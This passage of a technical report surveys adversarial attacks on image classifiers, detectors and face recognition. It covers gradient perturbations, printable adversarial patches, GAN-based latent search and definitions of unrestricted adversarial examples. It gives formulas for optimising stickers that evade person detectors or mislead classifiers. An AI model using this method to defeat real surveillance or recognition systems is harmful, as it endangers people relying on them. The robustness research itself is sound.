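# Generative adversarial networks as tools for making adversarial patches and semantic adversarial examples

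## Adversarial examples, patches and generative adversarial networks

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, designed to make a machine-learning model commit an error that a person would not. For example, an image classifier can mistake an altered photograph of a panda for another animal even though the photograph looks untouched. An adversarial patch causes the same sort of error with a visible pattern, such as a sticker, in one small part of the scene. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that learn from a collection of images how to produce new ones like them, such as faces, dogs or handwritten digits. Researchers began to make adversarial inputs with GANs because GANs can produce ones that look like ordinary pictures, whereas older methods leave either faint noise, which printers and cameras tend to destroy, or a pattern that anyone would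 notice.

The word "adversarial" has two meanings here. In "adversarial example", the adversary is a person who attacks a trained model. In "generative adversarial network", the word refers to two networks trained with opposing goals, which need not involve an attack. The model under attack, called the target model, may be a classifier, which gives an image one label; an object detector, which draws boxes around the objects in a scene; or a face-recognition system.

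### Small perturbations and gradients

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made a network misclassify images by adding a hardly perceptible perturbation, which they found by maximising the network's prediction error. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines an adversarial example in much the same way, as a natural-looking input made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one.

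To make "small" precise, researchers treat the image x as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and measure the change δ with a norm. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, list three common choices. L0 counts the pixels that change at all, L2 is the straight-line distance between the two images, and L∞ is the largest change to any single value. A norm-bounded perturbation keeps the chosen norm within a fixed limit ε, and finding one is an optimisation problem:

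maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here y is the correct label and L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights and adjusts them. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, which gives how fast the loss would rise if each pixel value were increased.

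Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The attack changes every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, an ε of 0.25 made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

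Their explanation of why small changes suffice is mostly arithmetic. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If each of n inputs moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average magnitude m, the total moves by εmn. The L∞ norm of the change stays at ε however many inputs there are, but the shift in the total grows with n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With an average weight magnitude of 0.01 (chosen for illustration), a change of 0.004 per value, about one brightness step in an 8-bit image, shifts the total by about 6. Random noise of the same size shifts the total far less, because its positive and negative contributions tend to cancel.

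Projected gradient descent repeats the step many times. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

where α is a small step and Π moves the image back to the nearest permitted one whenever a step overshoots the limit. They restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly. That led them to conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The method is expensive, though: according to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), an accurate estimate of a model's robustness may take thousands of iterations.

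Both methods are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the target model's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. The attacker can still build the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that a perturbation computed on one network could mislead a second network trained on different data.

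### Patches

A small change spread across a whole image is hard to reproduce physically. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues attacked face recognition with printed spectacle frames. Their near-invisible perturbations to the face altered each pixel by 1.7 on average, while printing and scanning alone introduced an average error of 22.9.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on invisibility. Their patch can take any colours but occupies only part of the image. In terms of norms, the limit on how far each pixel moves disappears, and a limit on how many pixels move takes its place. The usual way to write this uses a mask m, an array the size of the image with 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere:

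x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

The symbol ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, so the first term keeps the photograph outside the patch area and the second fills that area with the patch p. The patch replaces the pixels beneath it, whereas a norm-bounded perturbation adds to them. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) used this formula with a 42 by 42 pixel square in a 299 by 299 pixel image, about 2% of the area, and kept the square away from the main object.

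When they optimised a patch using only one photograph and one position, shifting it by a single pixel brought back the original label with high confidence. When they drew a new photograph and a new position at every step, the patches also worked on other photographs and in other positions. Patches restricted to valid pixel values made the attackers' chosen class the top answer in 74.1% of trials on unseen photographs.

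Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, had given this idea a general form, Expectation Over Transformation. The attacker chooses a distribution of things that may happen to the object on its way to the classifier, such as rotation, rescaling, a change of light or camera noise, and maximises the average result over that distribution. Brown and colleagues average over photographs x, locations l and transformations t:

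p̂ = argmaxₚ E[log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))]

The operator A transforms the patch and pastes it into the photograph at l, and ŷ is the label the attacker wants. Each optimisation step samples some of these conditions at random and follows the gradient for that sample. A patch that works on many different images is called a universal patch.

The averaging also works on real objects. Athalye and colleagues optimised the surface of a 3D-printed turtle for the label "rifle" and photographed it 100 times from varied viewpoints. The classifier classified 82 of the photographs as a rifle and 2 as a turtle. However, a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation.

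Brown and colleagues trained a single patch against five classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One of the five labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but changed its label to "toaster" with 99% confidence when the patch, printed as a sticker, was beside the banana. A plain picture of a toaster, used as a control, worked much less well. The printed patch also showed some transfer to a third-party phone app that they had not trained against, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the image. Karmon and colleagues concluded from the published curves that a white-box patch had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed in about 90% of the tested conditions.

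The two groups disagree about why patches work. Brown and colleagues argue that a classifier must give one label to an image containing several objects, and that the patch determines the label because it is more salient to the network than any real object. Karmon and colleagues tested this by computing which pixels would have to change to undo the error. In several cases, much of the needed change was outside the patch, and in some, very little was inside it. Their patches were far smaller than those of Brown and colleagues, so salience may still explain why the larger patches work, but it cannot be the full explanation.

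### Why pixel-by-pixel patches look garish

The loss in a typical patch attack has very little in it about appearance. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, made a patch that hides its bearer from a person detector, and they minimised

L = α · L_nps + β · L_tv + L_obj

The last term is the detector's highest score for the presence of an object. L_nps, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. L_tv is the total variation of the patch:

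TV(p) = Σ √((pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²)

The sum runs over all pixels and is low when neighbours have similar values. Sharif and colleagues added it to their own loss because natural images consist mostly of smooth regions and because a camera is unlikely to record extreme differences between adjacent pixels.

The patch cut the share of people detected to 26.46%, compared with 87.14% for a patch of random noise. The baseline without a patch is 100% by construction. The patch did not transfer well to a detector with a very different architecture.

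But no term in that loss compares the patch with a real object. The search starts from random colours and changes each pixel in whatever direction lowers the detector's score. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014) explains that total variation encourages regions of constant colour, so it removes the speckle but does not make the patch depict anything. The result is bright blotches, sometimes with fragments of a recognisable object among them. One of the patches from Thys and colleagues resembled a teddy bear, and Karmon and colleagues saw fur and eyes in theirs. *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) describes conventional patches as conspicuous even after smoothing.

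An attacker can force a patch to resemble a chosen picture. Brown and colleagues disguised a patch as a tie-dye peace sign, and it kept much of its effectiveness. As Karmon and colleagues read the results, however, the disguised patch had to cover about 35% of the image to work as well as the plain one did at 10%. This method also ties the patch to one particular picture, when an attacker would rather require only that it look natural.

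### How a GAN works

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed a method that learns this from examples. It trains two networks together. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training collection and not from the generator. They compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, each side improving because the other does. The objective is

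min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is over real images x and the second over random z. Both terms are high when D gives real images a probability near 1 and generated ones a probability near 0. Training alternates between adjusting D to raise the total and adjusting G to lower it, which pushes G to produce images that D scores as real. Early on, when the generated images are poor, the second term gives G very little gradient, so Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that at this stage G be trained to maximise log D(G(z)) instead.

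In theory, with unlimited capacity, training ends when G's images have the same distribution as the real ones and D outputs ½ for every image. This is not guaranteed in practice. One known failure is that G maps many different z to the same image, which would leave an attacker with few images to choose from.

The list z is called the latent code. Goodfellow and colleagues moved in a straight line from one code to another, and the generated digits changed gradually from one shape into the next. This continuity makes a GAN useful for search, since a small step in z gives a slightly different picture of the same kind. The generator is also differentiable, so gradients can pass from a target model back through the image to the code.

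A class-conditional generator takes a label y along with a latent code and produces an image of that class. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) used one such design, the auxiliary classifier GAN, in which an extra classifier rewards the generator for images that match the requested label. An attacker who requests a stop sign will therefore probably get one, without starting from an existing photograph. BigGAN, described in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018), is a large class-conditional GAN for ImageNet that lets users trade variety for image quality. StyleGAN, a family of GANs from Nvidia best known for photorealistic faces, first converts the latent code into a second code that controls each layer of the generator, which makes it easier to change features such as pose or hair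 separately.

GAN inversion looks for the code z* whose image G(z*) is as close as possible to a real photograph x, either by gradient descent on z or with a separate network that predicts the code. The match is rarely exact, but an attacker can then edit the picture by changing the code.

### What a GAN contributes to an attack

Suppose an attacker wants a sticker that makes a classifier misread a stop sign. In the masking formula, x is a photograph of the sign and p is the sticker. The pixel-by-pixel method changes p directly and produces bright blotches.

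With a generator G trained to produce images of flowers, the attacker can set the patch p = G(z), keep the generator fixed and change only the latent code z. The gradient runs from the classifier through the patch to z. Every candidate is an image the generator can produce, which limits the search to plausible images. How plausible they are depends on the generator and on whether z stays in the region that training covered. Song and colleagues, who generated whole images rather than patches, added a penalty for codes far from a random starting point. They still had five people label each result, because there was no bound on a small perturbation to guarantee that the image showed what it was supposed to show. Such images are unrestricted adversarial examples, which have no limit on their distance from an existing image.

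The discriminator can act as a critic instead. Here the attacker may change the sticker freely but minimises

L_attack(p) − λ · log D(p)

where L_attack is low when the classifier misreads the sign. The second term grows when the discriminator rates the sticker as unrealistic. It makes ugly stickers costly without ruling them out, and the weight λ sets how much realism the attacker will give up for a stronger effect.

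The attacker can instead train the generator itself, changing its weights until the stickers it produces mislead the classifier across many photographs of signs. Training is slow, but the generator can then produce a new sticker in a single forward pass from each new code, or from each new photograph if it takes one as input. By comparison, Karmon and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 iterations for one patch on one image. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between methods that optimise a single image and methods that learn a distribution of misleading images, and it counts diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator, among the latter. In practice, attackers usually train the generator with a discriminator, since otherwise nothing would keep its images realistic.

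Training the generator also changes what access the attacker needs. Gradient-based latent search is always a white-box attack, because each new sticker requires the classifier's gradients. An attack generator needs the target model only during training, which is known as a semi-white-box setting. In a grey-box attack, as Guo and colleagues use the term, the attacker instead knows only part of the model, such as its architecture but not its weights. An attacker who never had the target model must train the generator on a substitute, and the stickers then work only to the extent that they transfer to the target.

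## What makes an adversarial example unrestricted or semantic

Someone has to decide what a generated image shows before calling a classifier's label for it wrong, because no norm bound guarantees the image's content.

### Two definitions

Song and colleagues start from the set I of all digital images. A classifier f assigns one of K labels to every image in I, even pure static. An oracle o gives the true label, in practice whatever people would call the image, but only for images in a subset O of I. O contains the legitimate images, which are all those that look realistic to a human, including photographs with a little added noise. T is a set of test images from O.

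A perturbation-based adversarial example is any member of the set

A_p = {x ∈ O : some x′ ∈ T has ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x)}

The chain at the end packs in three requirements. The classifier labels the original x′ correctly, people give x the same label as x′, and the classifier gives x a different one. An unrestricted adversarial example only has to belong to

A_u = {x ∈ O : o(x) ≠ f(x)}

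Every member of A_p is in O and has o(x) ≠ f(x), so it is also in A_u, but some members of A_u are not in A_p. Song and colleagues give the example of a stop sign that an attacker manufactures from scratch, perhaps smaller than usual and in another font. It is an unrestricted adversarial example if people read it as a stop sign and the classifier labels it as something else, even if it is not close to any existing photograph.

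A_u also contains every ordinary test photograph that the classifier gets wrong, even though no attacker was involved. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, prefer to define an adversarial example as an input that someone designed to cause a mistake. This definition does not require the image itself to have any special property.

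Later usage is looser. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing such images on people, lists four properties that benchmark and competition papers tend to assume: the attacker modifies an existing image without a norm bound, people would label both versions identically, the classifier labels only the original correctly, and nobody who saw the new image alone would notice the modification. For simplicity, the framework's own definition also requires an original image, which excludes the images generated from scratch that Song and colleagues wrote about.

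### Neighbouring terms

"Semantic" describes the kind of change made to an image. Hosseini and Poovendran used the word in 2018 for photographs whose colours they had shifted while keeping the objects recognisable. The term now covers any change people can name, such as added make-up or a turned head. Recolouring a car can alter thousands of pixels by a large amount, so semantic examples usually lie far outside a small norm ball. They belong to A_u as long as people still recognise the object. Semantic examples require a starting image to change, which unrestricted examples in general do not.

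An "on-manifold" adversarial example lies on the data manifold, the thin region of pixel space that realistic images occupy. Almost every random combination of pixel values falls outside this region. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) studied errors that an attacker finds by moving within the manifold without changing the true label, in practice by changing a generative model's latent code. A photograph with faint adversarial noise is in O because it looks realistic to people, but it is probably off the manifold because no camera would record that noise pattern.

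"Natural" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) use it for generated inputs that are legible and lie on the data manifold. Given an original x, they search for the nearest latent code whose image x* satisfies f(x*) ≠ f(x). This condition compares the classifier's outputs for the two images and doesn't use a true label. In one experiment, the output changed from "church" to "tower" after the search sharpened a roof or turned a tree into a tower. If people would also call the new image a tower, the classifier is right and x* is not in A_u.

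Hendrycks and colleagues used the name "natural adversarial examples" differently, for unmodified photographs that they collected because classifiers mislabel them. These photographs are in A_u, but they fall outside the definition that Gilmer and colleagues prefer because no attacker designed them.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) made fooling images, which resemble nothing but which networks labelled with high confidence. Neither of the two definitions covers these images, because they are outside O, where the oracle gives no label. *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models* (Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan, 2020) extends the oracle to every image by adding two labels, ν for a natural image of something outside the K classes and φ for unnatural noise. A fooling image gets φ. The paper focuses on images that get ν but that an object detector still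 assigns to one of its classes, such as a company logo that a traffic-sign detector classifies as a danger sign.

### Three hard cases

Suppose an attacker asks a generator for a handwritten 1, and it produces a smudge that the classifier labels 7. If people can't tell what the smudge is, it is outside O and is not an adversarial example, however confident the classifier is. If people read it as a 4, it meets the definition of A_u, since 4 is not 7. But Song and colleagues count only images that people assign to the requested class, so they would record it as a failure. When they had people check the "1"s they had generated against one classifier, only 48.3% passed.

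Whether editing a face changes its true label depends on the task. If the target model classifies faces as smiling or not, an edit that makes the person look like someone else leaves the true label unchanged. If the model recognises individuals, the same edit changes the true label, so a system that no longer finds a match has made no error. Physical disguises complicate this further. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an intruder would rather wear a prosthetic mask that also fools the guard than spectacles that fool only the camera. Because the definition treats human judgement as the truth, the mask produces no adversarial example when the guard and camera agree, even though both are wrong about who is wearing it. The definition therefore leaves out some of the most effective attacks.

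The same thing happens when a patch covers the object. People can still read a stop sign with a sticker on one corner, but if the sticker covers the whole sign, a classifier that reports no stop sign is not making a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues note that an attacker could also put a bag over the sign or knock it down. That would still endanger a car that relied on seeing the sign, but it would reveal nothing about the classifier's mistakes. Patch experiments therefore have to leave enough of the object visible for the original label to remain correct.

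### The oracle problem

In norm-bounded attacks, the limit ε restricts the attacker and also provides the labels. An image within ε of a labelled one is assumed to have the same label, which Gilmer and colleagues call label propagation, so a computer can score the attack without human judges. The assumption is safe when ε is small enough, but norms only roughly match what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to see, yet for most images it is a large change in any of the usual norms. Among images at the same L2 distance from an original, some look nearly identical to it and others look badly damaged.

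A generated image comes only with the label the attacker requested, because there is no similar labelled image to take one from. Song and colleagues had five people label each image and took the majority answer, with an "N/A" button for images that were not legitimate or fitted no class. They checked this procedure on ordinary MNIST digits, and 99.6% of the majority votes matched the known labels. That is accurate enough to measure an attack that usually succeeds, but not to certify a classifier that errs on one image in a thousand, because the voters would make more mistakes than the classifier.

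Human checks are slow and cost money, and many researchers do without them. *How Real Is Real?* (2024) found that few papers on unrestricted attacks include tests of their images on people, and that none of those tests gave statistically significant results. Contests have been stricter. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) describes a contest that invited large, visible modifications that would not affect what people see in the image. According to *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022), human referees gave each submission a semantic score of 0 if its meaning had changed and 1 if it had not, and graded its quality from 1 to 5.

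### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) tried to settle the definition in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* by proposing a contest to tell birds from bicycles. Defenders would publish a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers would have full access to the model and could submit any image. One confident mistake on an unambiguous image would break the defence, and half the prize money would go to the first defence to survive 90 days. To stop a model from abstaining on everything, the rules required it to label at least 80% of a private set of clean images correctly.

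Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* explained that human labelling allowed the organisers to accept arbitrary images. Because a single wrong label could defeat a good defence, at least three people would inspect each image, and all of them had to answer "definitely yes" to one class and "definitely no" to the other. The largest bird or bicycle had to fill at least half the image, with no part cut off or hidden, and it could not be a toy, a drawing or a sculpture. Photorealistic renderings were acceptable, so a convincing bird from a GAN could have qualified. Defenders could appeal to a review board.

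These rules avoid the oracle problem by removing the images on which people might disagree, but they also exclude much of this report's subject. A patch stuck on the bird would disqualify the image because it hides part of the bird. A picture of a bicycle placed beside the bird would also disqualify it, because the inspectors had to rule out even depictions of the other class. The meaning of "occluded" was also open to doubt, and Ecosyste.ms' *Issues*, an index of questions on open-source projects, lists a request for the organisers to define it.

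The contest began with a warm-up that used three fixed attacks: small L∞ perturbations, small L2 perturbations, and rotations and shifts. On the leaderboard on the contest's page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, an undefended network has 1.6%, 4.0% and 92.2% accuracy on the three. In December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100% on all of them. Such a score is weak evidence of general robustness, as the organisers had said in advance. They had built a deliberately worthless defence that added random noise to the image and rounded the output to 0 or 1, and it completely stopped both small-perturbation attacks.

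In April 2020, the organisers were verifying the winning entry and preparing to launch the main contest, according to the copy of the page in Ecosyste.ms' *Awesome*. Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, a listing updated in December 2025, gives 17 September 2020 as the date of the last change to the code. The main contest seems never to have opened, so nobody has found out whether a defence could have lasted 90 days against attackers who may submit anything.

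### Should researchers study attackers without a norm bound?

The contest followed from an argument that Gilmer and colleagues had made two months earlier. They reviewed dozens of papers on defences and asked which real attacker would have to obey the usual rules, under which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. They sorted attackers by what they may submit:

| The attacker may submit | Example |
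|---|---|
| A change that nobody can distinguish from the original | No compelling case found |
| Any change that keeps the specific content | Restreaming a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Anything that looks like a real input | Passing a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| Anything that carries the required content | Spam, malware |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone |

Viewers of a pirated boxing match will tolerate cropping and odd borders, and spammers compose their images from scratch. Subtlety might help the attacker in each of these realistic cases, but it is not essential. Most of the attacks that researchers build with GANs fit the middle of the table. For example, an edited portrait has to keep its content, and a flower-like sticker has to look ordinary.

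Gilmer and colleagues supported the argument with an experiment on the MNIST classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which no one had broken within its limit of ε = 0.3 on the change to each pixel. They altered only background pixels well away from the pen strokes, so every digit stayed easy to read. Accuracy fell to 0%. A larger ε would not have fixed this, because a norm ball big enough to contain these images would also contain images of other digits. Even a randomly placed line across the image fooled the classifier, typically after about six tries, without any knowledge of the model.

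Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) accept in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the norm-bounded attacker is a highly limited model of real threats. But they argue that a precise limit lets a defender make a refutable claim, and that a model that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defences, also treats small-norm robustness as necessary but not sufficient.

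The definitions partly support this, since A_p is empty whenever A_u is empty. But the inference depends on the attacker being able to submit any image file. An attacker who has to hang a printed sticker in front of a camera cannot change each pixel by a single brightness step, so a model might fail the small-norm test and still resist that attacker.

A clear definition has not made robustness easy to measure either. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 published defences that later work had shown to be weaker than reported, and computing the worst case exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) adds that benchmarks test a single, arbitrary ε, and that a model that resists changes spread over the whole image may be much weaker against changes to a few pixels. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an essay mainly about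 language models, draws the opposite lesson from the slow progress, arguing that if researchers cannot solve even the carefully limited problem, there is little hope for the vaguer ones.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks, since Ian Goodfellow co-wrote the critique, the contest proposal and the reply. The remaining dispute is over the extra errors that many defences against small perturbations cause on ordinary images. These errors help an attacker who submits unaltered photographs until one is misclassified. In a passage of the critique written under his own name, Goodfellow objects that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. He would choose a model by estimating how often attacks will occur. For one defence the paper discusses, the extra errors are worth accepting only if attacks make up at least 7.1% of inputs.

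## Searching a generator for whole images that are misclassified

The simplest way to attack with a trained GAN is to keep the generator fixed and search for a latent code whose image the target model misclassifies. Between 2017 and 2020 several groups tried this, mostly on handwritten digits, house numbers and small portraits, which a modest GAN can produce convincingly and people can label quickly.

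### The nearest code that changes the prediction

To find the code nearest to an original input x that changes the classifier's output, Zhao and colleagues used the generator of a Wasserstein GAN, a variant in which a critic C replaces the discriminator. The critic gives each image a score on an open-ended scale, where a discriminator gives a probability, and training solves

min over G, max over C: E[C(x)] − E[C(G(z))]

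They chose this variant because it trains more stably. But a GAN only turns codes into images, and the search needs the code of x as its starting point. They therefore trained a second network, the inverter I, to work in the other direction:

minimise over I: E‖G(I(x)) − x‖ + λ · E[ℓ(z, I(G(z)))]

The first term encodes a real image, regenerates it and measures how much it has changed. The second starts from a known code, generates an image and checks how closely the inverter recovers the code, with ℓ as the distance between the two. The adversarial example is then

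x* = G(z*), where z* is the code nearest to I(x) with f(G(z*)) ≠ f(x)

They gave two ways of finding z*, neither of which uses gradients. The first, iterative stochastic search, draws 5,000 random codes from a thin shell around I(x), generates an image from each and runs the classifier on each image. If no label changes, the search moves to a shell 0.01 further out. Otherwise, it returns the code closest to I(x) among those whose images changed label. At these settings, finding an adversarial code at a distance of 1.6 takes 160 rounds and 800,000 queries.

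The second method, hybrid shrinking search, starts with a wide range of distances. If any sampled code changes the label, its distance becomes the new outer limit. If none does, the inner limit moves halfway towards the outer one. When the limits nearly meet, the search steps inwards from the outer limit until several rounds in a row find no code that changes the label. This method was about four times as fast as the first and gave similar results. Because both methods sample at random, the distance they return is an upper bound on the true minimum.

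The search uses only the classifier's predictions, so it also works on models that have no gradients. Zhao and colleagues compared a random forest of five decision trees, which was 90.45% accurate on MNIST, with LeNet, a small neural network that was 98.71% accurate. Over 100 test digits, the average distance from I(x) to the adversarial code was 1.24 for the forest and 1.61 for LeNet. Across 80 neural networks of varying size and training, the more accurate ones also tended to need larger changes. Zhao and colleagues suggest using this distance to compare classifiers when no labelled data are available.

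They also applied the search to text, using an autoencoder that converts short sentences to continuous codes and back. In one task, a classifier predicts whether a first sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. Given the first sentence "The man wearing blue jean shorts is grilling", all three of their classifiers correctly labelled "The man is walking his dog" as a contradiction. Changing the second sentence to "The man is walking by the dog" caused the least accurate classifier to label it as implied by the first. The most accurate classifier's prediction changed only after a much larger edit, to "A man is winning a race".

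The October 2017 version of Google Translate gave no class labels, so the search was for English sentences with two verbs whose German translations had lost one. In "People sitting in a living room eating", the German word for eating was joined to the word for living room, and the translation meant only that people were sitting there.

The distances have another possible explanation. A good classifier should change its answer when the digit itself changes, and the further the search goes, the more likely it is that the new image shows another digit and the classifier is right. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a small step in the code preserves the class, and that larger steps sometimes changed it. Their pilot study, with 20 digits and 13 responses to each question, is consistent with this explanation. People thought that 88% of the images made against the random forest looked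 handwritten, but only 71% of those made against LeNet. They judged how natural the digits looked and which was closer to the original, but not which digit each image showed, so the study cannot show how many of the images the classifier had actually misclassified.

### Song and colleagues' attack, step by step

Song and colleagues did not start from an existing image. They trained an auxiliary classifier GAN, whose generator g(z, y) takes a code z and a class y. They used every available image, including the test sets, because they assumed that an attacker can collect a lot of data. They trained their own classifiers on only the training images.

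Suppose the attacker wants a picture of a 3 that the target model f labels 8. The attacker draws a random code z⁰, sets z = z⁰ and then adjusts z by gradient descent to reduce

L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

The first term misleads the target model:

L₀ = −log f(8 | g(z, 3))

L₀ falls as f becomes more confident that the generated 3 is an 8. In the untargeted version, any wrong label counts as a success, and L₀ uses the wrong label in which f is most confident.

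The second term keeps the code near its random starting point:

L₁ = (1/m) Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0)

Here m is the number of entries in the code. With ε = 0.1, the setting for MNIST, moving an entry by 0.08 adds nothing to the term, while moving it by 0.5 adds 0.4/m. Without this term, searches from different starting points might all end at the same image for each class.

The third term uses c, the auxiliary classifier from the GAN's training, as a stand-in for a human judge:

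L₂ = −log c(3 | g(z, 3))

The third term penalises images that c no longer recognises as a 3. This helps only if c and f make different mistakes, and Song and colleagues hypothesise that they do. They set the term's weight, λ₂, to 0 in all their MNIST experiments, so it contributed only to the results on house numbers and faces.

After 100 to 500 steps, depending on the experiment, the attacker checks how the target model classifies the image. If the predicted class is 8, the attacker keeps the image; otherwise, the attacker draws a new z⁰ and starts again.

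A variant adds a little noise to the generated image:

x = g(z, y) + ε_attack · tanh(τ)

The array τ has one entry per pixel, and the attacker optimises it together with z. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the perturbation changes no pixel value by more than ε_attack. The attack combines latent search with an ordinary norm-bounded perturbation. If the "generator" only looks up test images by index and z is held fixed, only the perturbation remains, and the objective becomes similar to that of projected gradient descent.

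### Results against defended classifiers

The loop keeps only images that the target model misclassifies in the way the attacker wants, and human labellers see only those images. The "success rate" here is the share of them that at least three of five workers assigned to the requested class. It does not measure how often a search succeeds or how long it takes.

Song and colleagues first attacked two MNIST classifiers with certified defences, one by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang and the other by Kolter and Wong. A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a given image, no perturbation within a set limit can change the classifier's answer. With a limit of 0.1 per pixel, the proofs capped the success rate of any small-perturbation attack at 35.0% for the first classifier and 5.8% for the second. The team generated 1,000 images per digit against each classifier. People agreed with the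 requested digit for 86.6% of the images made against the first and 88.8% of those made against the second.

The two kinds of percentage have different denominators, because the caps apply to a fixed set of dataset images, whereas the attacker may discard any number of failed searches. Song and colleagues also say that their result does not break the defences, because the certificates were not meant to cover images made from scratch. The experiment does show that a classifier with such a certificate can still misclassify many legible digits.

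People accepted fewer than half of the 1s made against the first classifier and 57.3% of those made against the second, compared with at least 80% for every other digit. One likely reason for the gap is that a 1 is a single stroke, so there are few ways to change it without turning it into another digit or an unreadable mark.

An attacker could also defeat the certificates by making the perturbation larger. Song and colleagues raised the limit for projected gradient descent to 0.31 and 0.2 for the two classifiers, until it succeeded about as often as their own attack. They then showed people an adversarial image beside a real one and asked which was artificial. People picked out the perturbed images 92.9% and 87.6% of the time, and the generated ones 76.8% and 78.2%. The generated digits were therefore harder to spot, but people still did much better than the 50% expected from guessing. All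 five workers agreed on the label for only about half of the generated images, with some variation between datasets.

The next classifiers attacked had undergone adversarial training, which means training on perturbed images as well as clean ones. The datasets were MNIST, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CelebA (celebrity portraits, which the classifier sorted into male and female). This time the attack was targeted, with 100 images for each pair of requested class and intended wrong class.

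| Target model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Success of small perturbations | Generated images | Generated images with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, from Mądry and colleagues | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The perturbation figures are only a rough guide, because those attacks were untargeted and their success was the usual measure, the share of images that the classifier got wrong. Adding noise raised the result in one case and lowered it in another.

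To measure transfer, Song and colleagues gave other classifiers the images that had been made against the MNIST model in the table and approved by people. Without noise, most of the classifiers labelled nearly all the images correctly. A network with the same architecture but no adversarial training was right on 95.1%. The two certified classifiers did worse, at 77.1% and 84.3%. With noise, accuracy dropped further for most models, and the Kolter and Wong classifier fell to 63.0%, compared with 98.2% on ordinary digits. However, the noise could change each pixel by up to 0.3, three times the limit in that classifier's certificate, so much of the extra transfer may come from the noise rather than from the shape of the digit.

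### The linearity argument

Song and colleagues explain why such images exist by adapting the older account of small perturbations, in which many tiny changes to the inputs of a nearly linear model add up. Their version has four premises:

1. The target model has two classes and chooses between them by the sign of a score s(x), which is nearly linear in the pixels.
2. The generator is ideal, so g(z, y) is a legitimate image of class y for every code z.
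3. The target model labels the starting image g(z⁰, y) correctly.
4. The score is also nearly linear in the code, so that s(g(z, y)) ≈ w₁z₁ + … + w_m z_m + b.

Now move each entry of the code by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The score changes by

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_m|)

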